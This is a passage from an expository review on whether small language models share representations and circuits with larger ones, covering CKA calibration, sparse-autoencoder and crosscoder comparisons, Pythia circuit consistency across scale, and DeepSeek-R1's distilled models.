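Depth can also raise similarity scores by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to be higher. Both effects matter within a family because a flagship is usually wider and deeper than its small members. These effects alone could make a small model score higher with its flagship than with another small model.

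To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each row of activations is paired with the wrong input, and recompute the score many times. They take a high percentile of these shuffled scores (the 95th, for example) as a threshold τ and rescale the real score s:

calibrated s = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry. It comes from a repeat of the comparison of language and vision models on 204 pairs, with similarity scores calibrated against shuffled data. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the calibration recomputes that maximum for every shuffle. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour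 overlap stayed near 0.85.

Researchers still dispute the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question. Gröger and colleagues paired language models with image and video models, so the trend between two language models could differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that any such score depends on the inputs as well as the models. A score measured on captions may therefore not carry over to arithmetic problems.

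### Similar representations, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models that represent problems in similar ways also solve them in similar ways. They studied 16 instruction-tuned models from 8 families, 14 with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and 2 with about 70 billion. The models answered 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). Usama and Chang recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

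The models were more similar on problems they failed. Mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584), as did an analysis that included the two 70-billion-parameter models (0.901 against 0.839). The gap was wider in four base models, with 0.962 on the 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all four solved. Group size can't explain that gap, because chance CKA rises as the number of inputs falls, which would favour the smaller, solved group.

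Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads out more evenly on hard problems, which would blur the differences between models. In the six models they checked, attention was more evenly spread on problems that fewer models solved, but they note that this is only a correlation.

Mathematics shows the opposite pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. On HellaSwag the difference is only 0.007. The result therefore holds clearly on only two of the four benchmarks, science and common misconceptions, and averaging over all four hides this. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must do similar things. A high CKA on solved problems could not confirm this explanation, which they proposed after seeing the results and say needs independent testing.

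The second result is that similarity dropped in later layers. For each model, Usama and Chang trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They called the layers before the first successful probe "pre-decision" and the later ones "post-decision". Mean CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Both figures come from the last token of the prompt, so they don't measure similarity while the models write their answers. The size of the drop is uncertain, because Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis and do not reconcile it with the 0.274.

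They then asked whether models use their shared information. A probe trained on one model's activations predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers. That test had few problems to draw on, since all 14 models correctly answered just five of the same 800 problems. A broader test, on problems that at least ten models solved, changed 5.5% of answers on average across eight models. They conclude that the shared information about correctness has little influence on the answers.

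This is weak evidence about shared reasoning, because a model can answer without representing whether it will be right. In GPT-2 small, for example, a probe could learn that prompts repeating both names lead to more mistakes. Deleting that signal might leave the duplicate search and the name movers intact, so the model would complete the sentences as before. Another model could share the whole indirect object identification (IOI) circuit without this test detecting it. Disabling single attention heads had much larger effects than removing the probe's directions. In each of six models, disabling the most influential head that Usama and Chang tested changed between 20% and 63% of answers, though removing a whole head disrupts much more than information about correctness.

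The random baseline is the most useful result for interpreting CKA scores because it shows that a high score is possible without any learned mechanism. Networks with random weights had a mean CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the random networks, at 0.592 against 0.435. One likely reason is that random transformations roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so prompts that share many words stay close together in every untrained network.

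Usama and Chang infer that training makes initially similar models diverge, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. The baseline supports the first claim better than the second, because trained models could agree on learned distinctions that random networks lack and still have a lower overall score. The paper also doesn't explain how the 0.612 relates to the values between 0.83 and 0.90 for the same models on easy and hard problems.

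Usama and Chang do not report pairs within a family separately. By their classification, 10 of the 91 pairs are within a family: six among the Qwen models, three among the Gemma models, and Llama 3.2 3B with Nemotron-8B. Their averages therefore mostly describe unrelated models, and we can't tell whether models in the same family are more similar. However, CKA fell by more than 0.40 between the pre-decision and post-decision layers in 89 of the 91 pairs, so it must have fallen that much in at least eight of the ten pairs within a family. By this measure, belonging to the same family did not keep the late layers similar.

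### Features that unrelated models share

CKA compresses a whole layer into one number. A *sparse autoencoder* allows a more detailed comparison. It is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained one for each layer of two small models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the Pile, so the comparison varies the architecture but not the data.

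For each Pythia feature i, they searched for the Mamba feature j whose activations v correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens of text:

ρ(i) = maxⱼ corr( vᵢ, vⱼ )

The average correlation was 0.74. The same search in a second Pythia model, trained from a different random start, gave 0.76, and a second set of autoencoders on the original Pythia gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the random start did. The best matches were mostly simple features, which respond to a particular word, punctuation mark or digit. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

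Wang, Ge and colleagues also found induction circuits in Mamba with a structure like those in transformers, though Mamba often stores information about a token at the position of the next token. Mamba has no attention heads, so the two models can use roughly the same algorithm without sharing components. This is fairly good evidence that some mechanisms don't depend on architecture, although it comes from a simple mechanism in very small models.

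A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has a single activation but a separate output direction for each model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used one to compare a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model. They trained both from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories, and gave each five layers and the same number of active parameters. They sorted the features by the relative length of their two output directions and counted 18,940 (82%) as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

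The 82% figure is hard to interpret because similar lengths only show that a feature contributes about equally to reconstructing both models. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular, and they took this as a sign of overcounting. In their improved version, the directions matched closely only for features that the method had forced to be shared. Comparing directions is a doubtful test here, though, because two models trained from separate random starts have no common coordinate system, and a feature that means the same thing in both could point in unrelated directions. The 82% figure may be too high, but perpendicular directions alone can't show that it is.

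*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to unrelated production models. It built one feature dictionary for four base models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3), each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and its own decoder out of it. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variance in activations as separate dictionaries did. Of the 128 features most active in each model for the same token, an average of 59, or 46%, were common to all four models. For a typical feature, activations in different models had a correlation of 0.785.

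Part of this agreement comes from the training method, which rewards models for selecting the same features and reconstructing one another's activations. To check this, Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The frozen dictionary still explained about 98% as much variance in the fourth model as a dictionary trained separately on that model. The new encoder again learned from the other models' selections, but the dictionary could not adapt to the fourth model.

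Ognev and colleagues found weaker agreement when they compared what features do. For each feature, they calculated one score from the inputs it responds to and another from its effect on the output. Across pairs of models, these scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48. They describe the functional alignment as partial, and say that models may detect the same thing but use it differently when predicting the next token.

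These features all came from about 85% of the way through each model, deep enough to test the idea that late layers have little in common. The result suggests that late layers can share many features even where an overall similarity score is low. It doesn't directly contradict Usama and Chang, because Ognev and colleagues used ordinary educational web text rather than the final token of a reasoning problem.

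### Family, size and release date

Of the studies discussed here, only Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, weigh family directly against size. In a version revised in 2026, they compare 43 models from 10 families, with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models about 7,700 artificial sentences containing relative clauses, described by 12 properties such as the type of clause and the frequency of certain words. For each layer, they fitted a formula that predicts how far apart two sentences lie from the ways in which they differ:

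D̂(i, j) = √( dᵀ W d )

Here d lists the differences between sentences i and j, and W holds the learned weights. To see how much a property matters, the researchers shuffled its values and measured how much worse the predictions became. The list of these importance scores is the layer's *linguistic signature*. They then compared signatures layer by layer, stretching or compressing the sequence of layers when models had different numbers of layers.

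Models from the same family clustered together, even when they differed greatly in size. Jalouzot and colleagues tested which properties of the models best predicted similar signatures. Release date was the best predictor, followed by family. Parameter count, the amount of training text and depth contributed less, and the type of architecture contributed little. This is evidence that models in a family resemble each other more than unrelated models do, which partly supports using small family members. But developers often release the members of a family together, so release date may explain some of their similarity, and a fair comparison needs an unrelated model of about the same age.

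The family effect could have several causes, because a family usually shares its data, tokenizer, architecture and training recipe. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that identified overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similar representations. The ten families also differ in how closely their members are related. The Ministral 3 models inherited weights from a common ancestor, while the Pythia models were trained separately on the same text. Jalouzot and colleagues do not report whether signatures are more similar within families whose members are more closely related.

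Jalouzot and colleagues also left out the Pythia models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters because their layers showed no stable signature of the sentence structures under study. The family resemblance therefore holds only among models large enough to have a signature. A proxy that is too small could fail because it has no signature to compare with its flagship's.

### What a high score supports

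If the CKA between two models clearly exceeds the scores for shuffled inputs, random networks and unrelated models, some shared influence in training is a reasonable explanation. It doesn't follow that the models use the same algorithm. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) that similarity of representations and similarity of function can come apart completely in deep linear networks. The simplest case has two layers:

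y = W₂ W₁ x

If two such networks have the same W₁, their hidden activations are identical and their CKA is 1, even if their W₂ and outputs differ greatly. Conversely, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every output unchanged, but the CKA between the old and new hidden layers can fall well below 1 if A stretches some directions more than others. So a low score doesn't prove that two networks behave differently either.

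Usama and Chang nevertheless expect findings about how models process their input to carry over from one model to another, but not findings about reasoning in late layers. Their CKA scores make this a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by tracing a circuit in two models. The similar induction circuits in Pythia and Mamba fit their expectation about input processing. Findings about reasoning might carry over too, since a low CKA in late layers doesn't rule out a small shared circuit.

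A more informative test would compare the small model with both its flagship and an unrelated model of about the flagship's size, ability and release date, using the same inputs and calibrated scores. If the small model resembled the flagship more closely, that would be evidence that shared training had shaped the small model's representations, and would help researchers decide which layers to examine first. To find out whether the small model and flagship also share a mechanism, researchers would still have to intervene in both, for example by altering the position signal on the same IOI prompts and checking whether the preference for "Mary" falls in each.

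## Pythia: the same data and recipe at different sizes

Models in the same family usually differ in more than size. The small Gemma 2 models, for example, were trained on less text than the largest and also learned from a teacher model's outputs. Pythia avoids most of these differences. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built it to study how language models change with size and training. The main suite runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. None of the models had a teacher or went through post-training, so if two sizes share a mechanism, it can't have been transferred from one to the other.

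EleutherAI also released 154 checkpoints for each size. These are copies of the weights saved during training, from the random start to the last of 143,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so researchers can compare a small and a large model that have trained on exactly the same text.

Although all the models were trained on the same amount of text, the small ones are probably much closer to the limit of what they can learn. The 70M model was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, and the 12B model on only 25. The models also differ in their proportions, because depth, width and the size of the attention heads change at different rates.

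### Four tasks and their circuits

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used the checkpoints to follow circuits through training at several model sizes. They chose four tasks that small models can do and that researchers had already studied in other models. They measured behaviour at every size up to 12B but traced circuits only up to 2.8B, because tracing them in the two largest models would have taken too much computing time.

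| Task | Example | Right continuation | What they compared between sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Behaviour, types of head, circuit size, algorithm |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | Behaviour, types of head, circuit size |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | Behaviour, circuit size |
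| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | Behaviour, circuit size |

The evidence for a shared algorithm comes only from IOI. For greater-than, Tigges and colleagues briefly checked that the circuit resembled the known one, then tracked the types of attention head in it. The other two tasks depend mostly on MLPs, whose roles are harder to classify.

For IOI and pronouns they used the logit difference. Greater-than has many right answers, so they compared total probabilities instead:

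probability difference = Σ_{y>32} p(y) − Σ_{y≤32} p(y)

The subject–verb agreement task used the same kind of measure, with verbs that agree with the subject in the first sum and verbs that don't in the second.

Tigges and colleagues needed a quick method to find circuits at so many checkpoints. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates from the model's gradients how much corrupting an edge (a connection between two components) would change performance. EAP-IG scores all edges in a fixed number of passes through the model, whereas testing each edge separately takes longer in larger models. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

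### When abilities and heads appear

By the end of training, every model except the 70M reached about the same score on each task. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters also did not speed up learning. All models from 160M upwards learned greater-than at roughly the same rate. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it about as slowly as the 160M.

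Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time certain heads take to form sets this limit. At most model sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. These heads also contribute strongly to the finished circuits, which makes the explanation plausible, but timing alone can't prove it.

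A single run per size leaves open how much of any difference is due to chance. Trott addressed this with nine runs each at 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, every run starting from a different random seed. He studied heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on. For each head h, he averaged the attention A from each token to the one before it, over a sentence of n tokens:

R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A(i, i−1)

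He calculated this on sentences from ten English stories and followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training. In all four sizes the score rose sharply at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

The curves from two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were not. But any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the common starting point is better evidence that these heads develop in a similar way.

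Their position varied more. In the 14M models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although only the seed had changed. Across sizes, Trott found some tendency towards the middle layers but little consistency. So when a head sits at different depths in a small and a large model, size may not be the reason. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his results don't establish what the rest of the network does with the heads' output.

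### Different heads, same steps

Heads can also change roles during a single training run. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found that head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as "12" after "11", lost that function just as a head in another layer gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed stable.

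To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they worked backwards through the IOI circuit. They started with the name mover and copy suppression heads, which act directly on the output, then examined the S-inhibition heads, and finally the induction and duplicate token heads.

At each step they measured effects by *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They then calculated how much of the total effect came from heads K that passed a test for the expected role:

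share = Σ_{h∈K} |effect(h)| / Σ_{all h} |effect(h)|

If a model switched to another algorithm, unfamiliar heads would take over some of the effect and the familiar heads' share would fall. Tigges and colleagues found that this share stayed stable throughout training in all the models they tested, from 160M to 2.8B. They left out the 70M model because it never learned the task. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output.

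This is good evidence that the larger models follow the same three steps as the 160M model, though different heads carry them out. In Trott's terms, the circuits correspond in function and in the relations between their parts, but not in position.

The evidence is weaker at a finer level of detail. At a share of 50%, half the effect comes from heads whose role is unknown, and those heads could work differently at each size. The test for the third step was also lenient, because it accepted any influential head with an above-average score for induction or duplicate-token behaviour.

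Pythia-160M detects the repeated name with induction heads alone, while the other sizes also use duplicate token heads. Its circuit is therefore an incomplete description of Pythia-2.8B's, even at the level of head types. A lack of capacity doesn't easily explain the difference, because GPT-2 small is about the same size as Pythia-160M and has both kinds of head.

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. The copy suppression heads in Pythia behave similarly, but they mostly lower the score of the wrong name, which helps with the task. The main steps are otherwise the same in both families, although a different developer trained GPT-2 small on different text. The agreement among Pythia models may therefore have more to do with the task than with their shared training.

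Two more recent studies found less agreement between families. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that different families rely on different attention patterns for IOI and greater-than. Its companion, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), compares models of about a billion parameters and reaches the same conclusion for tasks that combine several simple operations. Their results need not contradict the comparison with GPT-2 small, because two models can both find and discard the repeated name using different attention patterns. But they suggest that shared training matters for the finer details of a circuit. Testing that properly would require the same measurements on several sizes of Pythia and on unrelated models.

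Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models needed more components in their circuits for the same task, which they attribute to more heads taking on each role. A researcher who knows only the small model's circuit might therefore disable the counterpart of one important head in a larger model and see little effect, because other heads do the same work.

A circuit can gain parts in a larger model and still take up a smaller share of the network, because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. On a different task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that kept 29–32% of the edges in Pythia-70M but only 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4B.

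### Why Pythia-2.8B stands apart

Pythia-2.8B follows the same steps as other Pythia models on IOI, but its representations are unusual. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) calculates CKA between the layers of the 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B models on text from the Pile. It uses an estimator that corrects for the high scores wide layers get by chance.

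The models' earliest layers were similar. Brown and colleagues suggest that these layers all join tokens into more useful units, for instance by recognising "birthday party" as a compound. However, they did not compare the models with untrained networks, which scored high in Usama and Chang's tests.

In the middle layers, the 1B and 1.4B models resembled the 6.9B model, but the 2.8B model resembled none of the three, even though it is the closest in size to the 6.9B. The difference begins in the early layers. In the other models, the first three layers form a block with similar activations, while in the 2.8B model this block has only two layers.

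Brown and colleagues suggest the size of the attention heads as a possible reason. Each head in the 2.8B model uses 80-dimensional vectors, compared with 256 dimensions in the 1B model and 128 in the 1.4B and 6.9B models. A quarter of each head's dimensions encode a token's position, so the heads in the 2.8B model have fewer of these too.

They did not test this hypothesis. One test would be to compare the 410M model, whose heads have only 64 dimensions, with the larger models. If narrow heads cause the difference, the 410M model should differ from them too. Chance could also explain the difference, because the study compared one run of each size, and the extra runs that Trott used only go up to 410M.

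The contrast with IOI is a warning against choosing a proxy by CKA alone. A researcher who did so would reject the 2.8B model as a stand-in for the 6.9B, although its IOI circuit might be just as informative as that of the 1.4B. (The two studies may have used different copies of the 2.8B model, because EleutherAI trained each size on both the full Pile and a version without duplicate documents.)

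### Changing the training data

Pythia keeps the data fixed, so it can't show whether small and large models respond alike when the data change. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with another set of models, ranging from 40 to 760 million parameters. They trained them on ten different collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and selections made by data-filtering methods. They then measured each model's loss, its error in predicting text, on six test sets. For each test set, they calculated

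r = corr_D( L_small(D), L_large(D) )

where L(D) is the loss of a model after training on collection D. A high r means that the data that help the small model also help the large one.

The losses correlated strongly even when the small model had used 175 times less training compute than the 760M model. With the smallest models, which used 370 times less, the correlation remained high on four of the test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. The two sizes agreed on the great majority of individual HellaSwag examples, but less well on individual SQuAD examples.

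Small models also helped trace which training examples influenced a prediction. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated each example's influence in image classifiers, then used the estimates to predict how the largest model's loss would change with its training data. When the estimates came from the largest model itself, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.21 with the actual losses. The correlation fell only to 0.19 when they came from models up to 1,000 times smaller, though both correlations are low.

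These results concern behaviour, and one of the study's own findings is the clearest reason not to extend them to mechanisms. On HellaSwag and COPA, another multiple-choice test, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with the large model's. A model that can only guess has no working circuit for the task, but its loss can still improve when the training text resembles the test in vocabulary and style. The large model's loss will improve for the same reason.

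On IOI, adding stories with two characters to the training data might likewise raise the score of "Mary" in both models, even if only one detected the repeated name. Small models can therefore help a developer choose training data even if they don't show how the large model will use it.

### Harder tasks and other open models

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, which made agreement more likely. They expect that harder tasks, which more algorithms could solve, could show different trends. Researchers could look for these trends in OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and checkpoints.

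*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2 on prompts with labelled examples. In some prompts a label occurs more than once, so a model can succeed by copying the repeated label. In others every label occurs only once, and the model has to retrieve the one that belongs to the right class. Both sizes could already copy at the earliest checkpoint tested. In the 1B model, disabling 16 duplicate token heads at that checkpoint lowered the margin in favour of the repeated label from +0.11 to −1.96.

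Only the 7B model learned to retrieve labels by class. By 630 billion tokens, its margin for the right label was positive and it answered 67% of these prompts correctly. The 1B model's margin was still negative after 4 trillion tokens. A researcher who studied the 1B model on prompts with repeated labels would find a mechanism that the 7B model also has, but might wrongly conclude that the 7B model learns from examples only by copying. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on this task at every checkpoint, so it could not have served as a proxy.

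The size a proxy needs therefore depends on the task. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could read from a model's activations which items a prompt had paired together. Probe accuracy stayed near chance in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but ended at a similar, higher level in the models with a billion parameters or more. Pythia-160M is large enough to serve as a proxy for IOI, but apparently not for this task. The result concerns what the models represent, so it doesn't establish that the larger ones use the same algorithm.

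Agreement also depends on which components are compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much a model's circuits overlap across different examples of one task. The median overlap was 88.6% for circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% for circuits made of single MLP neurons. If one model's neurons vary this much between inputs, there is little reason to expect a small and a large model to agree neuron by neuron. Tigges and colleagues found agreement between types of head, which may not extend to smaller components.

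The remaining difference between Pythia and production models is scale. The largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced the IOI circuit is about 17 times the size of the smallest, a wider range than separates Gemma 2 2B from Gemma 2 27B, so the ratio is realistic. However, the absolute scale is unrealistically small. Mistral Large 3 has about 240 times as many parameters as Pythia-2.8B, and Llama 3 trained on about 50 times as much text as any Pythia model.

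## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: training on a teacher's text

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and six smaller models that the company had trained on reasoning text from R1. Unlike the Pythia models, these six have a teacher, but DeepSeek used only the teacher's text, not its output probabilities, and the six inherited none of its weights. If they share an internal mechanism with R1, they either had it before this training or learned it from R1's text.

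### The recipe

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these contain reasoning, mostly about mathematics and code. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several solutions, kept only correct ones, and removed reasoning that was hard to read, for instance because it mixed languages. The other 200,000 examples cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and some come from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

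The average example has 5,355 tokens, so one pass through the data covers about 4.3 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.03% of the 15 trillion Meta used to pretrain Llama 3, so most of what a student contains must come from its original developer.

The students learned by ordinary next-token prediction. For a problem x and a written solution y, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p_student( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

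With unlimited samples from the teacher, the average of this loss would equal the cross-entropy used in logit distillation, because the frequencies of the sampled tokens would match the teacher's probabilities. The students trained on only a few solutions per problem, and only correct ones, so their data gave a rough and biased estimate of those probabilities.

The reasoning text came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training, after the first of two stages of reinforcement learning, so R1 is not quite the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. It appears to have fine-tuned R1 on the same examples before the second stage of reinforcement learning, so a similarity between R1 and a student could come from training on the same text.

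The table gives the percentage of problems each model solves in a single attempt. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
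| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Most of the students come close to R1 on MATH-500, but the smallest scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA Diamond, so it would be a poor proxy for R1 on that benchmark. The students clearly learned something from R1's text. When DeepSeek instead trained a 32B Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

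A model's written reasoning reveals more about its algorithm than its answer alone. A model like R1 uses its own text as working memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them again for later steps. A student that writes the same steps in the same order, and relies on them, shares the teacher's algorithm at that level of detail. The text doesn't show what happens inside the network between written steps. Suppose a teacher answered an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt by writing "John appears twice, so it must be Mary". Two students could both learn to write this sentence, one detecting the repeated name with duplicate token heads and the other with only induction heads, as Pythia-160M does.

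The students also cannot match R1 component by component, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and the students are dense. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token.

### What changes inside a student

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used crosscoders to compare the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students with the base models they came from. As in the comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models, both models share one dictionary of features. From their activations on the same token, a_A for the base model and a_B for the student, the crosscoder computes the feature activations f and then reconstructs a_A and a_B:

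f = ReLU( E_A a_A + E_B a_B + b )

â_A = D_A f + b_A and â_B = D_B f + b_B

E and D are learned matrices, the b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. With d_A,k and d_B,k as the directions of feature k in the base model and the student, training minimises

‖â_A − a_A‖² + ‖â_B − a_B‖² + Σₖ fₖ · ( ‖d_A,k‖ + ‖d_B,k‖ )

The last term charges every active feature for the length of both its directions. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the student, its direction in the base model adds to the cost without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. Baek and Tegmark could therefore sort the features by the student's share of the total length,

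share(k) = ‖d_B,k‖ / ( ‖d_A,k‖ + ‖d_B,k‖ )

where 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models and 1 means that only the student has it. (For this ratio they measured length as the sum of absolute values.)

The researchers trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on activations from halfway through the models, using 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning and 200 million of general text. Most features had a share close to 0.5. Among the 100 features most specific to the student, some were active during doubts about an earlier step, often marked by the word "wait", and others during checks of a result. The average share was highest for the 14B model, which may mean that larger students develop more features of their own.

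To test whether such features matter, Baek and Tegmark disabled those with a share above 0.5 that were often active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". The logits of these words fell considerably in the students but hardly changed in the base models. This difference is partly due to the selection, because features with a share above 0.5 have longer directions in the student, so removing them changes the student's activations more. Steering is better evidence. Adding the direction of a single feature made a student repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?", and adding another made its reasoning shorter and more direct.

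So fine-tuning on R1's text left most features in place and added or strengthened a few that affect how the student reasons. The crosscoder never received R1's activations, so we can't use it to determine whether R1 has features that work the same way.

### Directions that the base model already had

A student could build its reasoning from parts that its base model already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They had the distilled Llama 8B model write solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through the original Llama 3.1 8B and computed

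v = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation overall

using layer 10 and a window about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course. Adding this vector to the student's activations made it backtrack more, about as effectively as a vector computed from the student itself. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents something that fine-tuning turned into a trigger for backtracking. They don't know what it represents. Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary showed that it does not simply promote words such as "wait".

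The vector explains only part of the mechanism. It is present in much of the text, including places without backtracking, and the student sometimes backtracks when it is absent. The study also covers only one student.

In a version revised in 2026, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of a reasoning model can be rebuilt from its base model. They did this in three steps:

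1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences that the reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, according to the activations behind them.
2. For each category, they train a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.
3. The base model then solves new problems. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the experimenters add the matching vector to the base model.

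The reasoning model thus decides when to intervene and with which vector, while the base model supplies the machinery that the vector acts on. They measured success as

recovery = ( hybrid − base ) / ( reasoning model − base )

where each term is an accuracy. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models in the table learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and QwQ-32B learned from written demonstrations first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

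| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-distilled 1.5B | Text | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-distilled 8B | Text | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-distilled 14B | Text | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-distilled 32B | Text | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
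| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
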